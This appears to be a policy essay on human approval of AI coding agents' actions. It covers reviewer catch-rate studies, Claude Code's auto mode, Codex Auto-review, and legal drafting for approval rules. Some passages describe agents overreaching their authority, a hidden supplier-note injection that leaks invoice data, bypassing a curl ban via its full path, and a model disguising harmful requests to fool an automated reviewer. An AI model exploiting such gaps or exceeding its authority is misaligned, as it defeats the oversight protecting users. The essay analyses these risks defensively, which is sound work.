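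About 77% of the professionals said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to ration attention, because someone who managed it could approve routine commands without reading them and still catch most dangerous ones. But the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous and presumably unexpected, and most testers approved them. Either these professionals differ from the testers, or people notice fewer of the dangerous requests than they think.

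People who carefully review a coding agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Checking the code afterwards can't replace checking the action, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

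Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve things without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey can't establish what causes this, and its sample wasn't representative, but it gives regulators reason to doubt that high stakes alone will make people read requests carefully.

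### Experiments in which people caught more

Reviewers did much better in Yan's preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The participants, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action clearly distinguished between the two kinds, blocking 59.6% of the overreach while allowing 94.1% of the required actions.

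The results varied widely by action. Of these 34 people, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it, so some of the approvals counted as misses may have been deliberate.

Yan also tested whether people answer better when they see fewer prompts. For another 44 participants, software allowed eight of the required actions automatically and asked only about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no improvement on the people who answered all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to affect the answers, so filtering could still help someone who faces hundreds.

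Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the approval prompt showed. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying full invoice rows into report.csv, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is harmful only because the agent copied the full rows several steps earlier, and a conventional prompt doesn't show that step.

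Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
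| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, mostly because the prompts gave more information. The further gain from arranging that information better could be due to chance. Neither of the two fullest prompts did better than the other on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Overall, the results support the FDA's view that reviewers need to see the basis for a recommendation. But at 33 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take more than nine hours, about twice as long as with the short description.

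In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people could watch, approve or veto an agent's actions on manipulative web pages. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of this research, human oversight helped to avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

These catch rates are several times higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. The participants only had to judge requests, whereas the testers were trying to write software. Harmful requests were also more common, which gave participants reason to stay suspicious. They made up 7 of 18 requests in Yan's study and half in that of Hossain and colleagues, while the testers saw one in a whole session. The volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of harmless requests, while Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all requests. Real users are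 evidently more trusting, so the laboratory figures are likely too high for everyday work. The testers' figure may be too low, because they had nothing to protect. None of these studies measured how often attentive programmers catch harmful requests on their own projects, but the rate probably lies somewhere in between.

### Confidence and actual review

Two studies of people who checked an agent's finished work, rather than single commands, suggest that reviewers often can't tell when their review has failed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft with an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed a display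 that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent designed to make occasional mistakes. Some mistakes made an automatic test fail. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the visible tests but broke a written requirement. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

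A visible failure made people more alert, but a single correct task afterward may be enough to undo the effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent mistakes, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Time spent predicted the outcome much better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

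## How coding-agent users and vendors replaced individual approvals

Many programmers who tired of permission prompts have reconfigured their coding agents, either giving standing approval to whole classes of commands or turning the prompts off. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI added automated approvers, which answer permission requests in the user's place. Claude Code now uses one by default.

### From one command to every command

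Claude Code already asked before each edit or command in 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents. Users have since had several ways to approve more at once:

| What the user does | What the approval covers |
|---|---|
| Answers "yes" to a prompt | One command, such as a single run of the project's tests |
| Answers "yes" and "don't ask again" | Later commands of the same kind |
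| Writes a rule in a settings file | Every command that fits a pattern, such as all those starting with `python` |
| Starts the session in bypass mode | Nearly everything |
| Uses auto mode | No particular action, because software judges the actions as they come up |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't damage anything valuable. Bypass mode still prompts users before a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, but users can turn off those prompts too.

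By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run anything in the programming language Python, which can delete files or send them to a stranger. If all these percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule left the agent almost unrestricted. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

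In addition, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions presumably ran on isolated machines, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts covers only the requests that Claude Code still showed. A command that matched a standing rule or ran in bypass mode normally produced no prompt, so nobody had the chance to refuse it.

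OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's internal Codex users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One settings file pre-approved launching another copy of Codex with its restrictions switched off.

Rules that forbid commands can also fail. Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that a rule matches a command as written. A ban on `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, does not block `/usr/bin/curl`, the same program called by its full file path.

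### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that full auto-approval, without any manual approval, was more common among experienced Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40%. Auto mode did not yet exist, so these users had not handed their approvals to Anthropic's automated approver.

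Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

The interruptions are limited evidence that users monitor agents for safety. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, the most common were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). New users also have less need to interrupt an agent that keeps stopping for approval. A user can interrupt an agent that has been programming the wrong thing for an hour, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone notices it.

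People were also less involved in complex work. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic argues from these findings that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. An approval requirement would slow down a product Anthropic sells, but the low catch rates in its experiment with testers support part of the argument.

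### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the process works like this:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without review, as do commands that the user's narrow standing rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually inspect and undo them later.
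3. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow them. It first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the same information more carefully, and its second answer counts.

The second look makes auto mode more convenient but less strict. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the share of ordinary actions that auto mode blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

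The classifier judges whether the user authorised each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden on a web page can directly influence it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier should block it from deleting versions of the project on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

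In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. An approval step avoids this mistake if the user reads the prompt, because users, unlike the classifier, don't have to infer what they meant.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. If nobody is there to answer, as in many automated runs, the blocked action doesn't happen but the agent keeps working, whereas in the March version it had to stop.

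Users can still require approval for some actions by writing a rule that makes Claude Code always ask before running certain kinds of commands. They can also tell the agent in conversation not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it, and the classifier will enforce this. But that instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

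### From preview to default

Auto mode became the default within five months. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists it as a research preview. Anthropic first offered it to customers on its Team plan, added the cheaper Pro plan in May, and in June let users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms opt in.

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those on the cloud platforms initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Aleinikov reports that a new version in late September made auto mode the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again starting with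 the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users who had chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt to switch. Everyone else now has to change a setting to approve actions individually, which used to be the default. Claude Code also offers auto mode to people who return to manual approval, at the moment they are most likely to want it. Its prompt for approving a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

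### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex has to request approval for anything its sandbox doesn't permit. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent can answer these requests instead of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder and narrowly pre-approved commands | Whatever the sandbox already permits |
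| What the reviewing software receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions |
| What happens after repeated blocks | The user gets prompts again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What the user can do about a block | Retry the action with manual approval | Approve one retry, which the reviewing software can refuse again |

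According to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default in May 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report, however, that Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

Auto-review also approves nearly every action it reviews. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

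Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands, and a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Such a model could also do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

### What an approval costs

OpenAI's example shows how much time an automated approver can save. The most successful reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds per request. At that pace, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review 720 requests and less than two minutes to review three. Clicking through all 720 at two seconds each would still take 24 minutes and add little safety.

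The delay caused by an approval request can matter more than the work of approving it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had finished and produced three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If it had asked for permission at 10.05 p.m., it might have done nothing until morning. Zhou also runs three or four sessions at once, which would be hard if each kept stopping for an answer. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code use, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

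Anthropic reports that auto mode's users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may exist because early adopters may already have been the heaviest users, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra code. An employer who credits auto mode with half of the increase still has a strong reason to drop individual approvals. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation, which removes one reason to keep those approvals.

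The vendors also compete over how safely their agents work unattended. For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned a test in which web pages and other material contained hidden malicious instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But Anthropic's models resisted nearly all the attacks in bypass mode too, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added. Auto-review made a clearer difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the OpenAI model without it. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

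The writer Gwern Branwen predicted this kind of pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay replying to proposals to limit AI to giving advice. Branwen argued that a system that acts by itself will outperform one that has to wait for people, which gives its users an economic advantage. Branwen also argued that a system limited to advice would give worse advice, because an agent can improve its thinking by choosing which data to gather, which programs to use and how long to work on a problem.

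Coding agents fit both arguments. An agent can run tests to find out whether its code works, and each approval step delays the results. But this doesn't make the loss of approvals inevitable. Anthropic's February study gives some support to Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a choice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that it depended partly on what users chose to allow. Branwen argues that competition pushes those choices toward more autonomy.

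### Where people still insist on approving

Fear of liability has slowed this trend in some companies. At Nuro, engineers disliked approval prompts, but the company considered letting them bypass permissions too dangerous for legal and security reasons. Nuro still moved away from individual approval. Zhou began building a compromise in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but dropped it when auto mode appeared.

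Some users still approve the actions they consider most serious. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, and told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical, but their exceptions are sensible because a mistake in live infrastructure or an email can be hard to undo.

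Customers can also press vendors to keep the option of human approval, and administrators can still switch auto mode off for a whole organisation. Insurers could make human sign-off a condition of cover for certain actions. But an insurer pays for losses regardless of who approved the action, so if its claims data matched the results of Anthropic's experiment, it might charge more for human approval than for automated approval.

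### Approval without a person

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is technically accurate, since the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Under a law based on human review, however, the swap could change the deployment's legal status. If software alone approves a consequential action, no person has authorised it, so the deployment is an agent for that action, however good the software is.

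Existing legal definitions do not count a second model's approval as human review, even if that model catches more mistakes than a person would. In US contract law, the test for an electronic agent is whether it acts "without review or action by an individual", and an order that one model proposes and another approves still meets that test. Under European data protection law, a decision to close a driver's account is still solely automated if one model proposes it and another approves it.

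A single session can also include approvals by both the classifier and the user. Claude Code might run 200 commands that the classifier approved, ask the user about the next command after the classifier blocks three, and resume auto mode once the user allows it. A person has then reviewed that one command and none of the 200 before it. For the whole session to count as use of a tool, the company would have to turn auto mode off. Dangerous commands would then get through more often if its staff reviewed commands the way Anthropic's testers did.

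## How a law could specify approval for AI agents

If software approves 200 commands in a session and a person approves one, the legal status of the deployment depends on details that most laws leave out. A statute would have to specify which actions need a person's approval, how much one approval covers, what the reviewer must see, when the approval expires, who may give it and how fast, and what record remains. A company that finds approval expensive can look for a way around each of these rules, such as splitting an action into smaller ones, bundling many actions together, or relabeling an action.

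No law yet settles all of this for AI agents. The most useful models are the EU's rules on electronic payments, two recent California bills and official guidance from Singapore.

### The fate of two California bills

State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills. SB 833 concerned AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport. The March 2025 version, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions* (2025), required agencies to have someone review and approve "any plan or action" the AI proposed before it took effect. The bill exempted existing systems if a pause for review would destabilise them. It passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

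By July 2025 the exception had grown. The last version, in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), let an agency review the system's actions periodically, rather than approve them beforehand, if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Almost any agent bought for its speed might have qualified for the exception. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it died when the two-year session ended.

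Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, on discipline and dismissal at work, on 30 September 2026, the same day as several other AI bills that unions wanted, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in October 2025, calling it overly broad, Bloomberg Government reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

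The final text (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026) forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the output, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. An earlier draft, summarised by the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". Legislators softened this requirement, removed workers' right to sue, and dropped the duties on "deactivation", which might have helped drivers like those in the Uber cases.

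### Which actions need approval

SB 833's phrase "any plan or action" left little doubt about what it covered, but a rule that broad would stop most agents from being useful. The exception meant to fix this could have exempted nearly everything. A narrower rule has to define which actions are consequential. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers companies a starting point. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

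Whether an action is irreversible depends on time and effort, so the term is less objective than it sounds. IMDA counts payments and sent messages as irreversible, although a company can sometimes get its money back. Companies could also avoid the rule by relabelling actions. An agent that overwrites a customer's file with a blank one has destroyed it without "deleting" anything, and a refund can become an "account credit". A law could reduce this problem by describing results, such as money leaving the company or data that nobody can restore. It could also exempt actions that the company holds for a day with a working "undo" button, which would give companies a reason to build one.

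A limit based on value is easier to check, but splitting payments can get around it. If payments over $500 need approval, a $1,200 payment can become three of $400. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which governs how banks verify payers, addresses this problem. A bank may skip the full check for online payments of up to €30, but only until the unchecked payments exceed €100 in total or number more than five in a row. A law on agents would need similar running totals that cover all of a company's agents together. Otherwise, the company could divide the payments among ten agents, each with its own allowance.

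Effects on other people are the hardest to define. Software can read the amount of a payment, but it can't easily tell whether an email to a manager will get somebody fired. Legislators could instead list kinds of action, such as messages to outsiders, changes to access rights and decisions about individuals. Any such list will go out of date. IMDA's answer is to deny by default any new action for which the company has no approval policy.

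### Tying one approval to one action

Bundling works when an approval is vague about what it covers. EU payment law deals with this through "dynamic linking". When someone pays online, the bank must usually check their identity in two independent ways, for example with a phone they own and a fingerprint. The check also produces a code that belongs to that payment alone:

1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
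2. The payer confirms the payment with the two identity checks.
3. The system generates a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.
4. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code stops working and the payer has to approve again.

If the final amount is unknown, the code covers the maximum the payer agreed to. Chambers' *EBA Q&A Clarifies Strong Customer Authentication Requirements in Open Banking Solutions* explains that a bank may reuse part of the login check for a payment in the same session, as long as the code is still specific to that payment. Logging in therefore doesn't approve the payments made later that day.

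Dynamic linking would prevent a confused or hijacked agent from getting approval for one supplier and paying another. According to the law firm Ashurst, the identity check applies when an AI agent starts a payment on a payer's behalf.

A law could extend the technique to other actions, but the link would have to cover whatever could make the action harmful. For a payment, the amount and payee cover most of that. For an email, the link would need to include the text and attachments. In Hossain and colleagues' auditor example, the harm came from the contents of the attached file. Software can compute a short "fingerprint" of a file that changes whenever the contents do, so an approval linked to it would lapse if the agent swapped the file. But linking only ensures that the company does what the reviewer approved. If the file already held the full invoices when the reviewer approved the email,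 the approval would remain valid and the data would leave the company.

The EU rule also lets a payer approve a batch of payments with one code linked to the total and the list of payees. Under that wording, software could overpay one supplier and underpay another without invalidating the code. Banks may skip the check for recurring payments that the payer has already set up, which amounts to a standing approval. Regulators can also exempt secure payment systems used by companies, so the clerk who pays suppliers might never encounter dynamic linking.

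Long-lived access tokens are another weak point. According to a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, they may undermine the rule when they are linked to a user instead of a particular payment. An agent could keep using such a token after the approval that justified it. The EU is also replacing the underlying payment law. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect that companies will have to comply with the new law in the first half of 2028, after new technical rules on these checks.

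### What the reviewer sees

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, state the risk, and avoid long logs. It also suggests adding a confidence score. This could make automation bias worse, because a reviewer who sees "98% confident" may stop reading.

One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the effects in plain language, for instance that the command will make a compressed backup and leave the original database unchanged. This helps if the explanation is right, but if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, it may make the same mistake in both. A law could require the surrounding software to work out basic facts, such as the recipient, the amount and what will be lost, from the action itself and to present the agent's explanation separately.

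Under SB 947, a reviewer may corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, and so can have plenty of information and still miss an error. Suppose an employer's software recommends dismissing a site engineer because her laptop recorded no typing for three days. A reviewer who opens the log will see no typing and can call the output corroborated, but a short interview would reveal that she spent those days on a building site. The law mentions witness interviews and personnel files as possible evidence but doesn't require either.

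*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), an overview of US bills on human review, grouped SB 947 with bills that give human evaluation more weight, because the bill then required reviewers to compile their own evidence. The version Newsom signed no longer requires that.

### When an approval expires

An approval can become outdated before the agent uses it, for example because a supplier's bank details have changed. Dynamic linking largely avoids this, since each authentication code is valid for only one transaction. Approvals that cover more than one transaction need an expiry date.

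By default, CodeBuddy's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while its permission to run shell commands can be permanent for a project or a command. This is odd because shell commands can do far more damage. CodeBuddy partly compensates by requiring approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, though this works only if the software detects the difference.

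Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This is a short-lived standing approval with firm limits, but it can't prevent every error. The ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a margin, so it would not by itself stop an overpayment smaller than the margin.

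Legislators should specify in hours or days how long an approval lasts. If an approval lasts for a "session", a company can keep the session open for weeks. The law would also have to forbid automatic renewal, because it would turn a daily approval into a permanent one.

### Who may approve, how fast, and with what record

A law could borrow California's three conditions for a reviewer, which concern understanding, analysis and authority. For agents, it would also need to require proof that the reviewer is a person, because some agents can operate a computer screen and an employee could have a second agent press "approve". That proof could be modelled on the EU's identity checks and require a fingerprint or a separate device that no agent can control. It would show that a person was present, but not that they were paying attention.

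None of the models from the EU, California and Singapore limits how many approvals a person may give per hour. IMDA recommends monitoring response times, because very short ones may indicate automation bias or fatigue. A legal limit would also prevent an employer from demanding an impossible pace. It would have to count actions instead of clicks, or the employer could put 100 actions behind each click. Employers could still hire more people to click, as debt collectors did, but each person would have time to read what they approve.

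A limit on speed doesn't address other kinds of pressure. Khan reports that an early version of another California bill, SB 1011, would have banned performance metrics and designs that might push infrastructure workers to accept a model's recommendations. Such a ban would restrict the quotas managers set, which cause much rubber-stamping.

The record should include what the reviewer saw, how long they looked, what they decided and what the agent then did. Terminal 3 logs every step, including blocked actions, so that any later alteration can be detected. IMDA also suggests recording how often each reviewer refuses or changes an action, and looking for reviewers who differ sharply from their colleagues. Once these figures matter legally, reviewers could easily manipulate them, for instance by refusing a few harmless requests each day. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers justify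 their decisions in writing. Since a language model can write 400 plausible justifications in minutes, inspectors would have to check some justifications against the underlying cases.

An employer can try to escape SB 947's corroboration rule by claiming that the software was only one factor and that it did not rely "primarily" on the software. The law sets no boundary for "primarily", and Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* identified similar uncertainty in the vetoed bill about where "primarily" ends and "solely" begins. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the system, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

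The penalty is weaker than the burden of proof. Each violation costs $500, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. If the state discovered one violation in ten, the expected penalty would be $50 per violation, about the price of one hour of a reviewer's time.

### An agent that proposes 400 refunds a day

The drafting choices interact, as a simple example shows. A retailer's agent proposes 400 refunds a day, and one employee has to approve them. The retailer considers three schemes:

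| Scheme | Time per day | Attention per refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refund | 200 minutes | 30 seconds | Errors that take longer to find, such as one customer claiming under two names |
| Review the 20 largest | 100 minutes | 5 minutes for 20, none for 380 | Every error among the other 380 |
| Approve all 400 at once | 2 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Nearly everything, except perhaps an absurd total |

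The first scheme fits the definition of a tool best. Thirty seconds is close to the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on each request when, with the best prompt, they caught about three-quarters of the harmful ones. Harmful requests were common in that experiment, though, so an employee who spends more than three hours a day reviewing refunds that are nearly all correct will probably do worse.

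The second scheme works well if most of the money is in a few refunds. If the 20 largest average $500 and the rest average $25, the employee reviews $10,000 of the day's $19,500. A fraudster can avoid review by keeping each claim smaller than the twentieth-largest. The 380 small refunds cost the retailer $9,500 a day, even though it could argue that a single $25 refund isn't consequential.

The retailer could also have the employee check a random sample of 20 of the 380 small refunds each day, which would take another 100 minutes at five minutes each. If 19 of the 380 are wrong, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them on any given day, and a chance of over 99% during a working week. Fraudsters also can't tell which claims the employee will check. However, the refunds outside the sample still go out without approval, so sampling is a way to monitor an agent and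 doesn't turn it into a tool.

Under the third scheme, a person has formally approved every refund, so the scheme would satisfy a law that required only "approval by an individual". It would also satisfy a dynamic linking requirement for batches, as long as the total and the list of customers stayed the same. A limit of 120 refunds per hour would rule it out.

All three schemes miss refunds that the agent decides not to propose. If the agent rejects a valid claim, the employee never sees it, just as the hiring manager never saw the 480 applicants whom the software ranked too low. To protect customers as well as the retailer's money, an approval rule would have to cover refusals.

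### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A law could require measuring the results of review instead of regulating the time and information reviewers get. Airports already measure results with threat image projection. Software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that it was a test, and managers can see how many of these images each person finds.

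The same method would suit approval steps. The software could plant a harmful refund in the queue and block it if the employee approved it. Anthropic's experiment with coding testers worked in a similar way. Planted cases would expose the 0.3-second reviewer within a day, however the company had bundled or labelled the approvals.

Planted cases may also improve reviewers' attention. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Planted cases make harmful requests less rare, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking. The measured catch rate applies to review with regular tests, and the rate may fall if the tests stop.

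A reliable measurement takes time. If four of the 400 refunds each day are planted, an employee sees 20 in a working week. An employee who catches 16 of them has a measured catch rate of 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range to about four percentage points either way would take around 400 planted cases, or 100 working days. A regulator could get an answer sooner by testing a whole team, but would learn less about each member.

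Companies could also cheat by planting test cases that are easy to catch, such as a refund far larger than the purchase price. An independent body would have to supply the cases, keep them secret, and measure how often reviewers refuse good requests. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to plant.

A law could go further and make legal status depend on the catch rate. For example, a deployment might count as a tool if its reviewers caught at least 80% of planted cases, and as an agent if they didn't. This would reward companies for good review, however they achieved it. But developers could not know a product's status before selling it. The US exemption for medical software avoids this problem by depending on intended use.

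EU payment law is a more workable precedent. A bank or other payment provider may skip the identity check for payments that its software rates as low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. It must monitor that rate and show it to regulators on request, and it loses the exemption for the payments concerned if the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row. The provider gains a limited permission by keeping fraud low, but its legal category doesn't change. A law on AI agents could similarly allow retailers whose reviewers did well on planted cases to let the agent pay small refunds by itself.

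Fraud is easier to measure than bad approvals because victims tend to complain. A wrongly approved refund may go unnoticed, so regulators would depend on planted cases for much of their evidence.

If the results of Anthropic's experiment held elsewhere, a catch-rate test with a threshold of 80% would allow the automated check but disqualify human reviewers. Legislators who still wanted a person to approve would need a reason other than accuracy.

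### Whether approval rules do more harm than good

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors blame the people who oversee them. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

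Some of the bills Khan describes support the objection. Under one type, any human review of a document, such as a health care document, removes the duty to disclose that AI was involved. Khan warns that a cursory review can become "an escape clause".

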